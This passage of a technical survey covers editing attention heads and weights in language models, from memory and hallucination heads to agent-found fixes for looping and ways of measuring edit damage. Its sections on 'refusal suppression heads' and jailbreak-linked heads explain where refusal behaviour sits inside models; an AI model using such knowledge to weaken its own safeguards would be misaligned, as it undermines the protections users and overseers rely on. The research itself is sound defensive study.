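Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention alone may not be enough, because earlier work had located much of a model's factual knowledge in its MLPs. A head that copies a fact into the residual stream can only amplify what earlier layers have retrieved.

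The name "memory head" is also too broad. When Yu and colleagues applied the same factors to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more that were neither. The directions in which the head writes most strongly correspond mainly to geographical words. The head seems to recall places, and reversing it disrupts answers about other subjects without making the model rely on the prompt. They saw no substantial change in text quality in their narrow setting, but they did not measure general ability.

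### Heads that suppress refusal

Yin, Leong and colleagues (October 2025) applied the scaling formula to safety in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They studied reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, and trained a linear probe to predict from the residual stream whether a model would refuse. In these models, the probe's score rose during the reasoning to about the same level as in safer models of the same family, and stayed there. It then dropped sharply (they call this the "refusal cliff") at the last few tokens, the fixed text between the reasoning and the answer.

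To find the heads responsible for the cliff, Yin, Leong and colleagues scored each head by projecting what it adds to the residual stream there onto the probe's weights. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. They call these refusal suppression heads.

Their formula allows any factor, but they set it to zero in the reported experiments. Removing 3% of heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. For comparison, two unedited DeepSeek models used later in the paper gave harmful answers to 32.0% and 31.2% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The 3% presumably refers to all heads, although the wording in the abstract is 3% "of these heads", because the percentage is the cutoff that defines the group. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads.

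After scaling, they restore the output vector to its usual length to stop the model from producing broken text. A head scaled to zero has no output to restore, so this step must act on something larger, probably the output of the whole attention block. If so, it amplifies the block's other heads. Even with this step, they warn that generation can collapse when too many heads are missing. They removed 10% of heads only when measuring the probe's score, which more than doubled, and removed 1% and 3% when the model had to write answers.

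The edit's effect on reasoning ability is unknown, because the paper reports scores on MMLU-Pro and the harder half of the ARC science questions only for models that the researchers fine-tuned instead of editing. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drop in the probe's score reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench to 5.0% and 3.0% in the two models and lowered their MMLU-Pro scores by 1.0 and 0.7 points. The researchers tested the head edit only on harmful requests, so the results would not show whether an edited model had started to refuse harmless ones.

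Yin, Leong and colleagues themselves recommend the fine-tuning and list three drawbacks of the head edit:

- One activation carries information for several tasks at once, so changing it for safety may harm performance elsewhere.
- Self-repair can undo part of the effect.
- Existing software does not support interventions inside the model.

The third drawback applies mainly to the length correction, which depends on the text and so cannot be stored in a fixed matrix. Zeroing a slice of $W_O$ needs no special software.

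### Partial scaling compared with removal

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues mainly study a method for training a model to respond the same way to a plain request and to the same request in manipulative wording. While looking for the mechanism behind jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), they also tested both partial scaling and full removal on the same individual heads.

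Gautam and colleagues first shortlisted heads using measures that take little compute, such as changes in the length of a head's output. They then tested removing the shortlisted heads on a set of training prompts and selected those whose removal reduced compliance most. On new jailbreak prompts, the unedited model complied 74% of the time, and removing the selected heads greatly lowered that rate. The edited model handled harmless requests nearly as before, although they call the edit coarse.

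Multiplying the outputs of such heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects. Adjusting their attention scores instead worked no better. Gautam and colleagues conclude that partial scaling approximates removal poorly.

In both this experiment and the refusal-cliff experiment, removing selected heads made models comply less often with harmful requests. The refusal-cliff paper's formula suggests that partial scaling would adjust the effect gradually, which conflicts with the evidence that intermediate factors do little. The paper reports no result for a partial factor.

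The tipping-point arithmetic offers one explanation. If a jailbreak has pushed the model well past the point of complying, halving a head's output may leave the model there, while removing the head brings it back. Gautam and colleagues also kept the heads that had worked best at a factor of zero, which favoured removal. Of their three scaling factors, only 0.5 weakens a head. The other two, 1.5 and 2, amplify it, which should increase compliance if the head contributes to it. The case against gentle scaling therefore rests mostly on one value.

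The experiments differ in other ways too. One concerns the end of a long chain of reasoning and the other a manipulative prompt. They use different scores to select heads, and only the refusal-cliff edit corrects the length of the output. Scaling either set of heads by a series of factors, from 1 down to below 0, would show whether the effect has a threshold or grows steadily.

### Object hallucination in vision-language models

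Partial scaling has worked better against object hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the image. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, removed each of the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B in turn and ranked them to find those whose removal made hallucinated words less likely while affecting correct words less. The heads they found gave 4.75 times as much attention to text as to the image, compared with 1.35 times for heads at the other end of the ranking.

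They then scaled down only each head's attention to text. This reduced hallucination, while scaling up attention to the image had no effect. Their two methods based on this finding, one applied during generation and one using fine-tuning, reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of up to 1.7.

Weakening whole heads can shorten a model's output. According to *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025), suppressing the heads in LLaVA that attend least to the image reduced hallucination but also shortened the captions and lowered their F1 score, which penalizes both missed and invented objects. Suppressing the heads that attend most to the image roughly doubled hallucination. Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025) report a better trade-off in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, with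 hallucination scores up to 2.7 times lower and no loss of F1.

In a related edit with the same drawback, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) trained low-rank updates on 32 heads and added a controller that acts during generation (*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*). The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

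The most detailed test of scaling is *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It scaled whole attention blocks and MLPs, rather than single heads, in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models whether a certain object was in an image, choosing absent objects that often appear alongside the ones shown. To find the components behind false "yes" answers, they added noise to the image, restored one component at a time to its original output, and compared the effects on correct and hallucinated answers.

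They then multiplied the outputs of the components linked to hallucination by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The best factor was 0.25 for one model and 0.5 for the others. Hallucination fell by 40% to 76%, and no model lost more than 2 points of accuracy. Because false "yes" answers became rarer, models whose accuracy did not improve must also have given fewer correct "yes" answers.

In LLaVA-1.6, halving all 30 hallucination components lowered accuracy by 9 points. Halving only the ten strongest lowered the hallucination rate from 5% to 3% without reducing accuracy, although on 400 test questions this is a difference of at most eight answers.

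The choice of components mattered. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen components by the same factor increased hallucination by 3 points on average in the three models tested this way, and by 7.2 points in Llama-3.2-Vision. Removing the components that support correct answers reduced accuracy to chance in every model.

Scaling also reduced hallucination more than editing a single direction in the same components. Inference-time intervention had a smaller effect, and projecting out the average difference between hallucinated and correct answers had none on the test questions. The strongest single direction accounted for only 45% to 69% of the variation linked to hallucination. Scaling weakens all directions together, so it doesn't need to isolate the right one, but it also weakens whatever else the component outputs.

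The benefit carried over only partly to other errors. Scaling the same components by the same factors reduced mistakes about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models, but noticeably reduced mistakes about attributes such as colour in only two. Liu and colleagues present the scaling as a test of their explanation and say it is not ready for practical use. Halving an entire attention block is also a much bigger change than halving one of its heads, so these results support partial scaling of heads only indirectly.

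### Choosing the factor

No formula predicts the best factor. It was −0.7 for the memory head and 0.25 or 0.5 for the hallucination components, while 0.5 achieved little on the jailbreak heads that worked at 0. Editors therefore run a sweep, in which they try a range of factors and measure the behaviour at each one. A sweep limited to values between 0 and 1 would have missed the best setting for the memory head, and it would also miss useful amplification. (The next section describes an AI agent that amplified a single head.)

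The best result from a sweep overstates the benefit unless the chosen setting is tested on new data. Liu and colleagues chose their settings on 100 questions and tested them on 400 others. A model that hallucinates on 5% of questions will do so on about five in a sample of 100, with a standard deviation of about two, so some settings will produce only two or three hallucinations by luck. With four factors and seven numbers of components, this could happen in up to 28 settings.

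Tuning a separate factor for each head makes the problem worse, which may be why rescaling did badly in Singh and colleagues' comparison with rotation. The held-out data should also include prompts with different wording and topics. Yu and colleagues tuned their factor on 200 prompts, and it worked on almost 63,000 others built from the same template but failed on CounterFact.

The sweep must also measure side effects at every factor, using ordinary text and tasks that require long answers. An editor can then choose the factor closest to 1 that changes the behaviour enough. If only removing or reversing the head works, there is no milder scaling to use for that head.

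## Weight edits found by an AI agent

The edits described so far follow procedures that researchers designed. In November 2026, several groups instead let an AI agent inspect a model's weights and decide what to change. Most worked on the same fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba. In its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, the model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens.

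Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published the first such edit in a blog post on 2 November. According to IT之家's news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python environment for reading and changing the weights of a model that often looped, and up to 50 forward passes on practice problems. Astra traced the loops to a direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write, and changed 131,072 of their output weights, about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%. In Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra could raise accuracy only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit seems to have helped by reducing loops rather than by adding mathematical ability. It changed no attention heads, but later work builds on it.

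### How Keel finds an edit

*Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to questions about images, using Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B. Both models have 24 layers. Six use ordinary attention, and the other 18 use linear attention, in which each head keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to each one. Both kinds of layer have an output matrix that writes to the residual stream.

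The process starts with a failure census, in which the unedited model answers 512 practice questions. An answer counts as a loop if it reaches the limit of 16,384 tokens and its last 6,000 characters compress to less than 15% of their original size. In the 0.8B model, 47% of answers reached the token limit, and 85% of those ended in repetitive text. 64% of the answers that finished were correct.

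The editor, again GPT-6 Astra, receives the census and the goal of clearly reducing the share of answers that run out of tokens without significantly lowering accuracy. Accuracy alone is too noisy to guide the search, because its standard error over a few hundred questions is about three points, as large as the likely gain. In the session that produced the 0.8B edit, loops fell by more than two standard errors in 18 of 31 comparisons, but accuracy rose by that much in only one.

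In each turn of a session, the editor either runs Python code or requests one of its 40 forward passes. A pass can have the model answer up to 512 questions or return its internal activations on up to 256 texts. The editor can also look at the images and replace them with plain grey to see how much the model relies on them. The software blocks gradients, training, and changes to the input embedding, the final normalisation and the output layer.

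Several editors work independently, because a single session often fails. The software then compares each finished edit with the original weights on 1,000 questions that no editor saw. An edit passes if it lowers the share of answers that run out of tokens by more than two standard errors and raises accuracy by any amount. The software keeps the most accurate edit that passes. If the best two edits change different matrices, it also tests them together.

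The evidence for each stage is uneven:

- Four of the five editors that had neither the census nor the objective made no edit, but they also had only 25 passes.
- On the 2B model, the selected edit came from two editors that had the census but not the objective. Of the two that had both, one made no edit and the other's edit failed the test.
- The claim that editors need to see the images rests on one text-only session. Its edit lowered the share of answers that ran out of tokens by 7.1 points, but failed because accuracy changed by −0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.6.
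- The three candidate edits for the 0.8B model averaged 51.8% on the final benchmarks, and the selected one scored 51.9%. Selection helped more with loops, which fell to 4.3% of all answers instead of 6.3%.

### The attention edits and their controls

For the 0.8B model, the editor compared the residual stream during repetitive thinking with the stream at matching tokens in normal thinking, which gave one loop direction per layer. It then projected these directions, at half strength, out of the attention output matrices of layers 8 to 22 (counting from zero). The edit covers every head in those 15 layers, so it is specific to layers and directions but not to heads.

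The editor had earlier tried editing single MLP neurons, a single head and smaller groups of layers, without a clear, lasting effect. It ran controls on 128 practice questions with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives changes in percentage points, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points.

| Edit to layers 8–22 | Loops | Out of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop direction removed from attention outputs | −31.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
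| Loop direction removed from MLP outputs | +25.0 | +5.9 | −6.2 |
| Loop direction amplified in attention outputs | +18.8 | +3.9 | −4.3 |
| Random direction, edit of the same size | −3.9 | −7.0 | +2.0 |

The first three rows are good evidence that the attention outputs influence looping through this direction. The last row weakens the claim that the direction also explains the better results. The random edit left most loops in place, yet fewer answers ran out of tokens and slightly more were correct. On this sample, it would have met both thresholds of the repair test. Removing the loop direction at full strength mostly turned loops into long reasoning that didn't repeat itself but still ran out of tokens.

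Half strength worked better at the full limit of 16,384 tokens. On 1,280 new practice questions, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 8.3 percentage points. The editor never tested the random direction at that limit, so the most important control for accuracy is missing. Most of the effect on loops came from the 12 linear attention layers. Editing only those layers lowered the loop rate by 22.7 points, while editing only the three ordinary attention layers lowered it by 5.9.

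The edits to the 2B model target individual heads. One editor found a repetition direction in two heads of layer 11 and two of layer 15, and reversed the sign of those heads' output along it. On the editor's diagnostic questions, removing the direction reduced the loop rate from 25.0% to 13.3%, and reversing it reduced the rate to 7.1%.

The other editor multiplied the output weights of head 4 in layer 19 by 1.5, which raised accuracy on its diagnostic questions by 7.81 points. Multiplying the weights by 0.5 lowered accuracy by the same amount. Amplifying the neighbouring head 5 by an equal norm also lowered accuracy, so the gain did not come simply from strengthening the layer's output. But this control tested only one other head, and 7.81% is only 5 questions in 64 or 10 in 128. On the 1,000 held-out questions, which give a more reliable result, amplifying head 4 raised accuracy by 2.9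 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The software kept both editors' edits, which together raised accuracy on the held-out questions by 4.2 points.

Fan and colleagues also ran a second round on the repaired 0.8B model. The selected edit changed six numbers, one in each of six linear-attention heads, which made those heads' running summaries decay eight times faster. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.4%.

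### Accuracy and loops on six benchmarks

Fan and colleagues' headline results are for a deployed system that differs from the attention edit. On the 2B model, the system adds budget forcing, which ends the reasoning after 15,360 tokens and asks for an answer. On the 0.8B model, the system contains no attention edit. It starts from Takehi and colleagues' edit and adds a second edit to the MLPs of layers 15 and 17 to 20.

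Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of all answers that end in a loop, both in per cent. The benchmarks cover visual mathematics (MathVista and MathVerse), general reasoning about images (MMStar), visual hallucination (HallusionBench), judging whether an object is present (POPE) and finding where to click on a screenshot (ScreenSpot-v2).

| Benchmark | Original | Attention edit alone | Deployed system |
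|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, MathVista | 50.6 / 25.4 | 54.3 / 5.5 | 59.5 / 0.4 |
| 0.8B, MathVerse | 21.3 / 52.2 | 24.2 / 7.7 | 30.8 / 1.0 |
| 0.8B, MMStar | 47.3 / 25.9 | 52.1 / 4.3 | 57.4 / 0.4 |
| 0.8B, HallusionBench | 61.1 / 12.9 | 65.1 / 1.6 | 65.7 / 0.0 |
| 0.8B, POPE | 86.5 / 1.9 | 86.9 / 0.0 | 86.7 / 0.0 |
| 0.8B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 22.2 / 49.3 | 28.8 / 8.3 | 36.4 / 0.0 |
| 0.8B, average | 48.2 / 27.9 | 51.9 / 4.6 | 56.1 / 0.3 |
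| 2B, MathVista | 70.9 / 13.0 | 72.9 / 2.9 | 74.5 / 0.2 |
| 2B, MathVerse | 45.3 / 28.7 | 47.8 / 2.6 | 53.7 / 1.0 |
| 2B, MMStar | 61.5 / 14.1 | 64.7 / 2.2 | 66.7 / 0.3 |
| 2B, HallusionBench | 68.1 / 8.4 | 72.9 / 2.0 | 74.0 / 0.2 |
| 2B, POPE | 85.8 / 2.7 | 87.6 / 1.0 | 86.8 / 0.1 |
| 2B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 59.4 / 27.9 | 76.4 / 4.6 | 78.1 / 0.2 |
| 2B, average | 65.2 / 15.8 | 70.4 / 2.6 | 72.3 / 0.3 |

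The attention edits removed most loops and raised accuracy on every benchmark, though four of the 12 gains were not statistically significant. The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-v2 in the 2B model, even though the practice questions contained no screenshots of this kind.

Simpler methods did about as well. On the 0.8B model, all the alternatives Fan and colleagues tested had higher average accuracy than the attention edit alone, including a penalty on repeated tokens (52.7%) and budget forcing (53.5%). A fixed recipe that projects the difference between failed and correct answers out of both attention and MLP outputs also had higher accuracy (52.9%), but it produced no acceptable edit for the 2B model.

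Most of the deployed 0.8B system's advantage comes from Takehi and colleagues' edit, which reached 55.0% alone. The further gain of 1.1 points was not quite significant. On the 2B model, budget forcing alone reached 71.3%, and adding the attention edit gained another point (95% interval 0.04 to 1.95).

Despite the average gains, after the attention edit the 0.8B model missed 550 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered 810 that it had previously missed. Some of these changes are due to chance, because each version gave only one randomly sampled answer per question.

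Fan and colleagues did not measure the edited models' perplexity or KL divergence on ordinary text, or test them on programming, text-only knowledge or conversation. They tested the models only in thinking mode. An edit to every head in 15 layers could easily affect the tasks and modes they did not test.

### A gradient edit that acts as a constant

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, tested whether ordinary training could repair the same 0.8B model as efficiently. The model attempted problems from the MATH training set with thinking switched off. Syed kept 7,111 correct answers and rewrote them as short, finished reasoning. For each weight, he then summed the absolute gradients over part of this data, and he trained only the weights with the largest sums.

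The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in thinking mode with a limit of 4,096 tokens, averaged over two runs.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4 |
| 140 weights with the largest gradients | 39.0 |
| 1,398 weights with the largest gradients | 42.9 |
| 1,398 random weights | 16.3 |
| 139,750 weights with the largest gradients | 45.5 |
| 139,750 random weights | 43.4 |

The choice of weights made a large difference in edits of 1,398 weights but very little in edits of 139,750. Takehi and colleagues' edit was close to the larger size, so changing only 0.016% of the weights is not in itself evidence of precise targeting.

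The unedited model scored 41.0% with thinking off. The training therefore mostly raised accuracy with thinking on to the level the model already reached without it. Accuracy also improved on GSM8K, where the largest edit raised it from 13.6% to 56.1%, but not on programming. HumanEval scores fell from 27.4% to 23.8% with thinking on and from 34.1% to 29.3% with it off, although neither drop was statistically significant.

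In the edit of 1,398 weights, 888 (64%) lie in just four columns of the linear-attention output matrices of layers 0 to 2. Each column carries one entry of a head's output into the residual stream. These entries hardly change from token to token. The one in layer 2, for example, has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If entry $c$ stays near its mean $\mu_c$, changing its column by $\Delta_c$ adds nearly the same vector everywhere:

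$$b \approx \sum_c \mu_c\, \Delta_c$$

The model's linear layers have no bias terms, so training appears to have used these entries as a substitute for one.

Syed tested this on a separate edit that trained only the four columns and scored 44.9%. Training four random columns of the same matrices gave 20.5%. He then added three fixed vectors, one per layer, to the unedited model. On 96 problems, this model scored 45.8%, against 42.7% for the four-column edit and 11.5% for the original. Adding the vectors lowered the KL divergence from the edited model from 0.108 to 0.010, but also led the model to finish 57 answers instead of 69.

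The evidence is weaker for the original edit of 1,398 weights. Keeping only the 888 weights in the four columns gave about 25%, and keeping only the other 510 gave about 33%. The model finished roughly 60 to 65 of 500 answers with either part alone, but about 340 with both. The constant vector is an important part of this edit, but Syed did not test whether the other 510 weights also act as a constant.

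He also combined the gradient edits with Takehi and colleagues' edit, not with Keel's. With 32,768 tokens, the agent's edit scored 52.1% in his reproduction and the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%. With 4,096 tokens, the agent's edit scored 6.7% and the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5%. The agent's edit lets the model reason for a long time, but the model often doesn't finish. The gradient edit makes the model stop early and give more wrong answers.

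Adding the 139,750-weight edit to the agent's edit at half strength raised accuracy to 62.2% and roughly halved the number of tokens. At full strength, the combination scored only 49.7%. Syed used the test questions to choose among three strengths, so 62.2% is slightly optimistic, but quarter strength reached 59.8%.

### Inferring a cause from a successful edit

Fan and colleagues conclude that loops start in the attention outputs of the middle layers, but their controls show only that changing those outputs affects looping. Takehi and colleagues' agent stopped most loops through two MLPs, and Syed stopped most of them with near-constant vectors in the first three layers.

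Where an agent finds a repair also depends on which parts of the model it may change. Keel's rules exclude the output layer, but Kundu (2026) let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 edit that layer of the same model in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Claude shrank the final normalisation, which makes sampling more random. It also made the word "Wait" less likely and the end-of-thinking marker more likely. Together, these changes raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 6.7% to 58.1%. The change in randomness alone raised it to 20.9%.

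Repeated searches under the same rules can also produce different edits and gains. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), three searches on this model and task all edited the MLP in layer 23, but differently, and gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The agent kept the original weights in six of 16 searches across two models and seven benchmarks.

An agent's description of its own edit also needs checking. Syed examined the released weights from Takehi and colleagues' edit and found that it multiplies what 64 neurons in each layer write along the loop direction by −5. The edit therefore reverses the neurons' contribution to the loop signal and makes it five times as large, whereas the news report describes the edit as weakening that signal.

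Syed also compared how two of the repairs act inside the model. On looping text, the agent's edit lowered the cosine between the residual stream at layer 15 and its loop direction from 0.214 to 0.065. The four-column edit also stopped most loops but left the cosine at 0.206. The signal along the loop direction can therefore be strong during looping without being the only thing that sustains it. Measuring Keel's attention edit the same way would show whether it acts on the signal that Takehi and colleagues' agent found or on a third one.

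## Measuring what an edit costs

An edit can damage how a model writes, what it can do, or how it responds to ordinary text unrelated to the target behaviour. Researchers measure this damage in different ways, and an edited model can do well on one measure but fail badly on another.

### Fluency

The most common check is perplexity on a fixed text, usually from Wikipedia. It takes little compute and immediately shows severe damage. But the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, so its own mistakes can't build up. A model that repeats itself when generating an answer may still score well on this test.

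The alternative is to score what the edited model writes. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, had the unedited model do the scoring. The "head" in the name is the output layer that produces the logits, not an attention head. Their edit rescales a few directions in the vector that enters this layer. If $y_i$ is the edited model's answer to prompt $x_i$ and $T_i$ is its length in tokens, the tail perplexity is

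$$\mathrm{TailPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i \sum_{t>1} -\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{\sum_i (T_i - 1)}\right)$$

The sum skips the first token because the edit acts only there. Most values rose, but all stayed below 2.51 across four models and three tasks. Low values are unsurprising, because from the second token onwards the unedited model was scoring text it had generated itself. The measure would be a stricter test of a permanent edit to an attention head, because such an edit affects every token.

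*ContextBench* (2025) supports the general idea of scoring text this way. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their average ratings closely followed the texts' cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94). The ratings covered the full range, so the correlation doesn't show that the score can detect small losses in fluency. He et al. caution that the edited model gives different answers, so a change in tail perplexity can reflect content as well as fluency.

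Tail perplexity is a poor check for repetition, because a loop is easy to predict. Researchers who edit facts therefore use n-gram entropy, which measures how varied a text's word pairs and triples are. Let $f_n(g)$ be the share of a text's $n$-word sequences that are equal to $g$. Then

$$H_n = -\sum_g f_n(g) \log_2 f_n(g), \qquad \text{fluency} = \tfrac{2}{3} H_2 + \tfrac{4}{3} H_3$$

*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives this formula. *LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) print the second term with the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint because it would reward repeated triples.

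Published scores are in the hundreds, which is consistent with taking half of this sum and multiplying it by 100. On that scale, a 100-word text that never repeats a pair of adjacent words scores about 662. A text that alternates between two words has two equally common pairs and two equally common triples, so it scores 100.

### Collapse after many edits

Fang and colleagues used this score to test 2,000 successive fact edits to Llama-3-8B. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score from 635 to 234, a loss of variety equivalent to going from about 82 equally common word sequences to about five. Yet 83% of the edits had worked by the usual measure of success. Dai and colleagues object that, under this measure, an edit succeeds if the new answer has become more likely than the old one, even if the model doesn't give the new answer.

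The damage grows with the number of edits. AlphaEdit's score hardly fell over 2,000 edits, but it dropped to 421 when Wang and colleagues continued to 10,000. By then, all the existing methods they tested on Llama-3-8B scored close to zero on six language-understanding tasks. Their own method, LyapLock, gives more weight to preserving old outputs whenever the accumulated error exceeds a limit. It scored 617 and still did well on the six tasks after 20,000 edits.

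The same experiments show that n-gram entropy can stay high when a model writes varied text that has little to do with its subject. After 10,000 edits with an older method called ROME, GPT-J's entropy score fell only from 622 to 615, but a measure of the vocabulary its text shared with reference texts on the same subject fell from 29.6 to 2.9. In the paper that introduced ROME, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), human raters also noticed a loss of fluency that the entropy score did not reflect. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses a direct count of repeated sequences of one to four words, which has the same weakness.

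These methods edit MLPs, and researchers usually edit attention heads once rather than thousands of times. The collapse mainly matters to anyone who plans to apply many head edits to the same model, because the harm the first edit does to general capability is a poor predictor of the harm from the hundredth.

### Drift on ordinary text

KL divergence can detect changes that perplexity does not. If an edit makes the right word more likely in some places and less likely in others, perplexity can stay the same while KL divergence grows. However, KL divergence does not show whether the changes are harmful.

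Because the divergence is an average, it can also hide rare but large changes. Pinpoint tuning moved Llama-2-13B by 0.0026 per token on web text. An edit that changed only one token in 2,000, with a divergence of 5 at that token, would have about the same average, 0.0025. Yet a divergence of 5 is enough for a word that the original model was certain of to fall to a probability of 0.7%. The web texts behind the 0.0026 were also short, so that figure doesn't measure changes on long documents.

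### Tests of particular abilities

Benchmarks measure abilities directly, but each covers only a narrow set. Multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU usually require only a one-token answer, so they can miss damage that builds up over a long answer, as they did when Sok and colleagues removed heads from Qwen3-4B. Mathematics and programming tests detect such damage better, but their scores also drop when the answer format changes, which may have nothing to do with ability. IFEval measures instruction-following with requests that a program can check, such as a length limit.

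Long-context tests measure whether a model can find or keep track of something far back in the text. They are especially relevant to head edits because only attention heads can carry that information to the answer.

### Large losses behind a small rise in perplexity

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, give the clearest evidence that perplexity can miss serious damage. They used the fact that any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

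$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0$$

Each piece links one input direction $a_k$ to one output direction $b_k$, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives its strength. The edit deletes the strongest 1% of the pieces, rounded up, which is two pieces in a head of rank 128.

Shihab and colleagues edited every attention head and MLP matrix in a range of layers (16 to 24 in Llama-3.1-8B) rather than selecting heads. They treated each head separately and each MLP matrix as a whole. The edit deletes few directions, but these hold 31% to 41% of the matrices' total squared weight, depending on the model.

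They measured accuracy on five tests that call for written reasoning, including GSM8K, and perplexity on WikiText-103:

| Llama-3.1-8B, weights edited | Average accuracy lost (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 19.5 | 0.10 |
| Values and outputs | 11.6 | 0.08 |
| MLPs | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| All attention weights | 23.1 | 0.16 |
| Attention and MLPs | 27.4 | 0.22 |
| Random directions | 2.0 | 0.05 |

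Perplexity rose more after the edits than after the random control, but the size of the rise was a very poor guide to how much accuracy fell. The query and key edit raised perplexity twice as much as the control did but reduced accuracy almost ten times as much. For any model with a perplexity above 4.4, even the largest rise in the table would stay within a 5% limit.

The exact losses are less certain than the contrast, because another table in the paper lists the average loss from the query and key edit as 22.8 points instead of 19.5.

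The two measures can diverge. Suppose an edit halves the probability of the right token at 1% of token positions and changes nothing else. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 2 ≈ 0.007, so a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.07. But if a mathematics solution contains five of those positions, and the original model got each one right 96% of the time, the chance of getting all five right falls from 82% to 3%.

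The errors that Shihab and colleagues found are consistent with this. They compared 400 answers before and after an edit. Variable-binding errors, in which the model attaches a number to the wrong person or quantity, rose from 12% to 33% of answers, while arithmetic errors rose only from 20% to 24%. The share of attention that heads put on the relevant earlier tokens also fell by 18 percentage points.

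The query and key edit lowered other scores by different amounts. Accuracy on long-context coreference, which requires keeping track of who or what a text refers to, fell from 73.6% to 61.8%. IFEval fell from 71.4% to 67.9%, and WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 76.8% to 74.9%. The coreference questions use templates from GSM8K, so the coreference result is not fully independent of the mathematics result.

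The norm of a weight change is no better than perplexity for measuring how much an edit harms general capability. When the researchers added a random change with the same rank and singular values as the deleted pieces, and so the same norm, the five-test average fell by 3.1 points, compared with 22.8 for the deletion.

The study shows that low perplexity cannot rule out such harm. Because it edited all heads in nine of 32 layers, it does not show that editing a few heads does similar harm.

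### How much of a difference is noise

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a change of 1.22 points is two problems. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{164}} \approx 0.031$$

at 20% accuracy, or about 3 points. For the difference between two independent scores it is 4.4 points. The HumanEval losses of 1.2 and 2.4 points after pinpoint tuning are well within that.

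GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error is 1.3 points at 34% accuracy. Pinpoint tuning's gain of 1.6 points on Llama-2-13B could be noise, but the loss of 8.6 points after full fine-tuning is too large to be noise, as are the losses of 21 to 29 points that the Doshisha group found in newer models.

Because the original and edited models answer the same problems, a paired comparison is more precise. It ignores the problems on which both succeed or both fail, and counts only those that the edited model lost ($b$) or gained ($c$). The standard error of the difference is then at most

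$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

If an edited model loses 14 HumanEval problems and gains 10, the net drop is four problems. The standard error is 3.0 points, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. Losing four problems and gaining none is stronger evidence of the same drop, but the p-value is still 0.125. Even with no gains, the model must lose six problems for the p-value to fall below 0.05, so a single paired run on HumanEval cannot establish a drop of less than 3.7 points.

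Pairing needs the result for every problem, which many papers do not publish. Fan and colleagues used pairing for Keel. Shihab and colleagues used a version that resampled the original questions at least 10,000 times, keeping the results of both edits on each question together. They also corrected for making 20 comparisons, since one in 20 would otherwise look significant by chance. The deletion did more damage than random changes in all 20 comparisons, and the difference remained significant in 18 after the correction.

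When a model samples its answers, its score varies between runs. Averaging ten runs, as Sun and colleagues did for ThinkEdit, removes most of that variation but does not correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. One HeadEdit setting lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 5.2 points on MATH-500 and raised it by 3.8 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The GPQA-Diamond figure averages five runs, but the test has only 198 questions, so the gain may not hold for other science questions.

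A statistically non-significant loss is also weak evidence that an edit is harmless. Suppose an edit changes the result on 10% of problems and lowers true accuracy by 2 points. Detecting that drop four times out of five takes about 2,000 problems, which is more than the GSM8K test set has and about twelve times as many as HumanEval has.

### Over-correction

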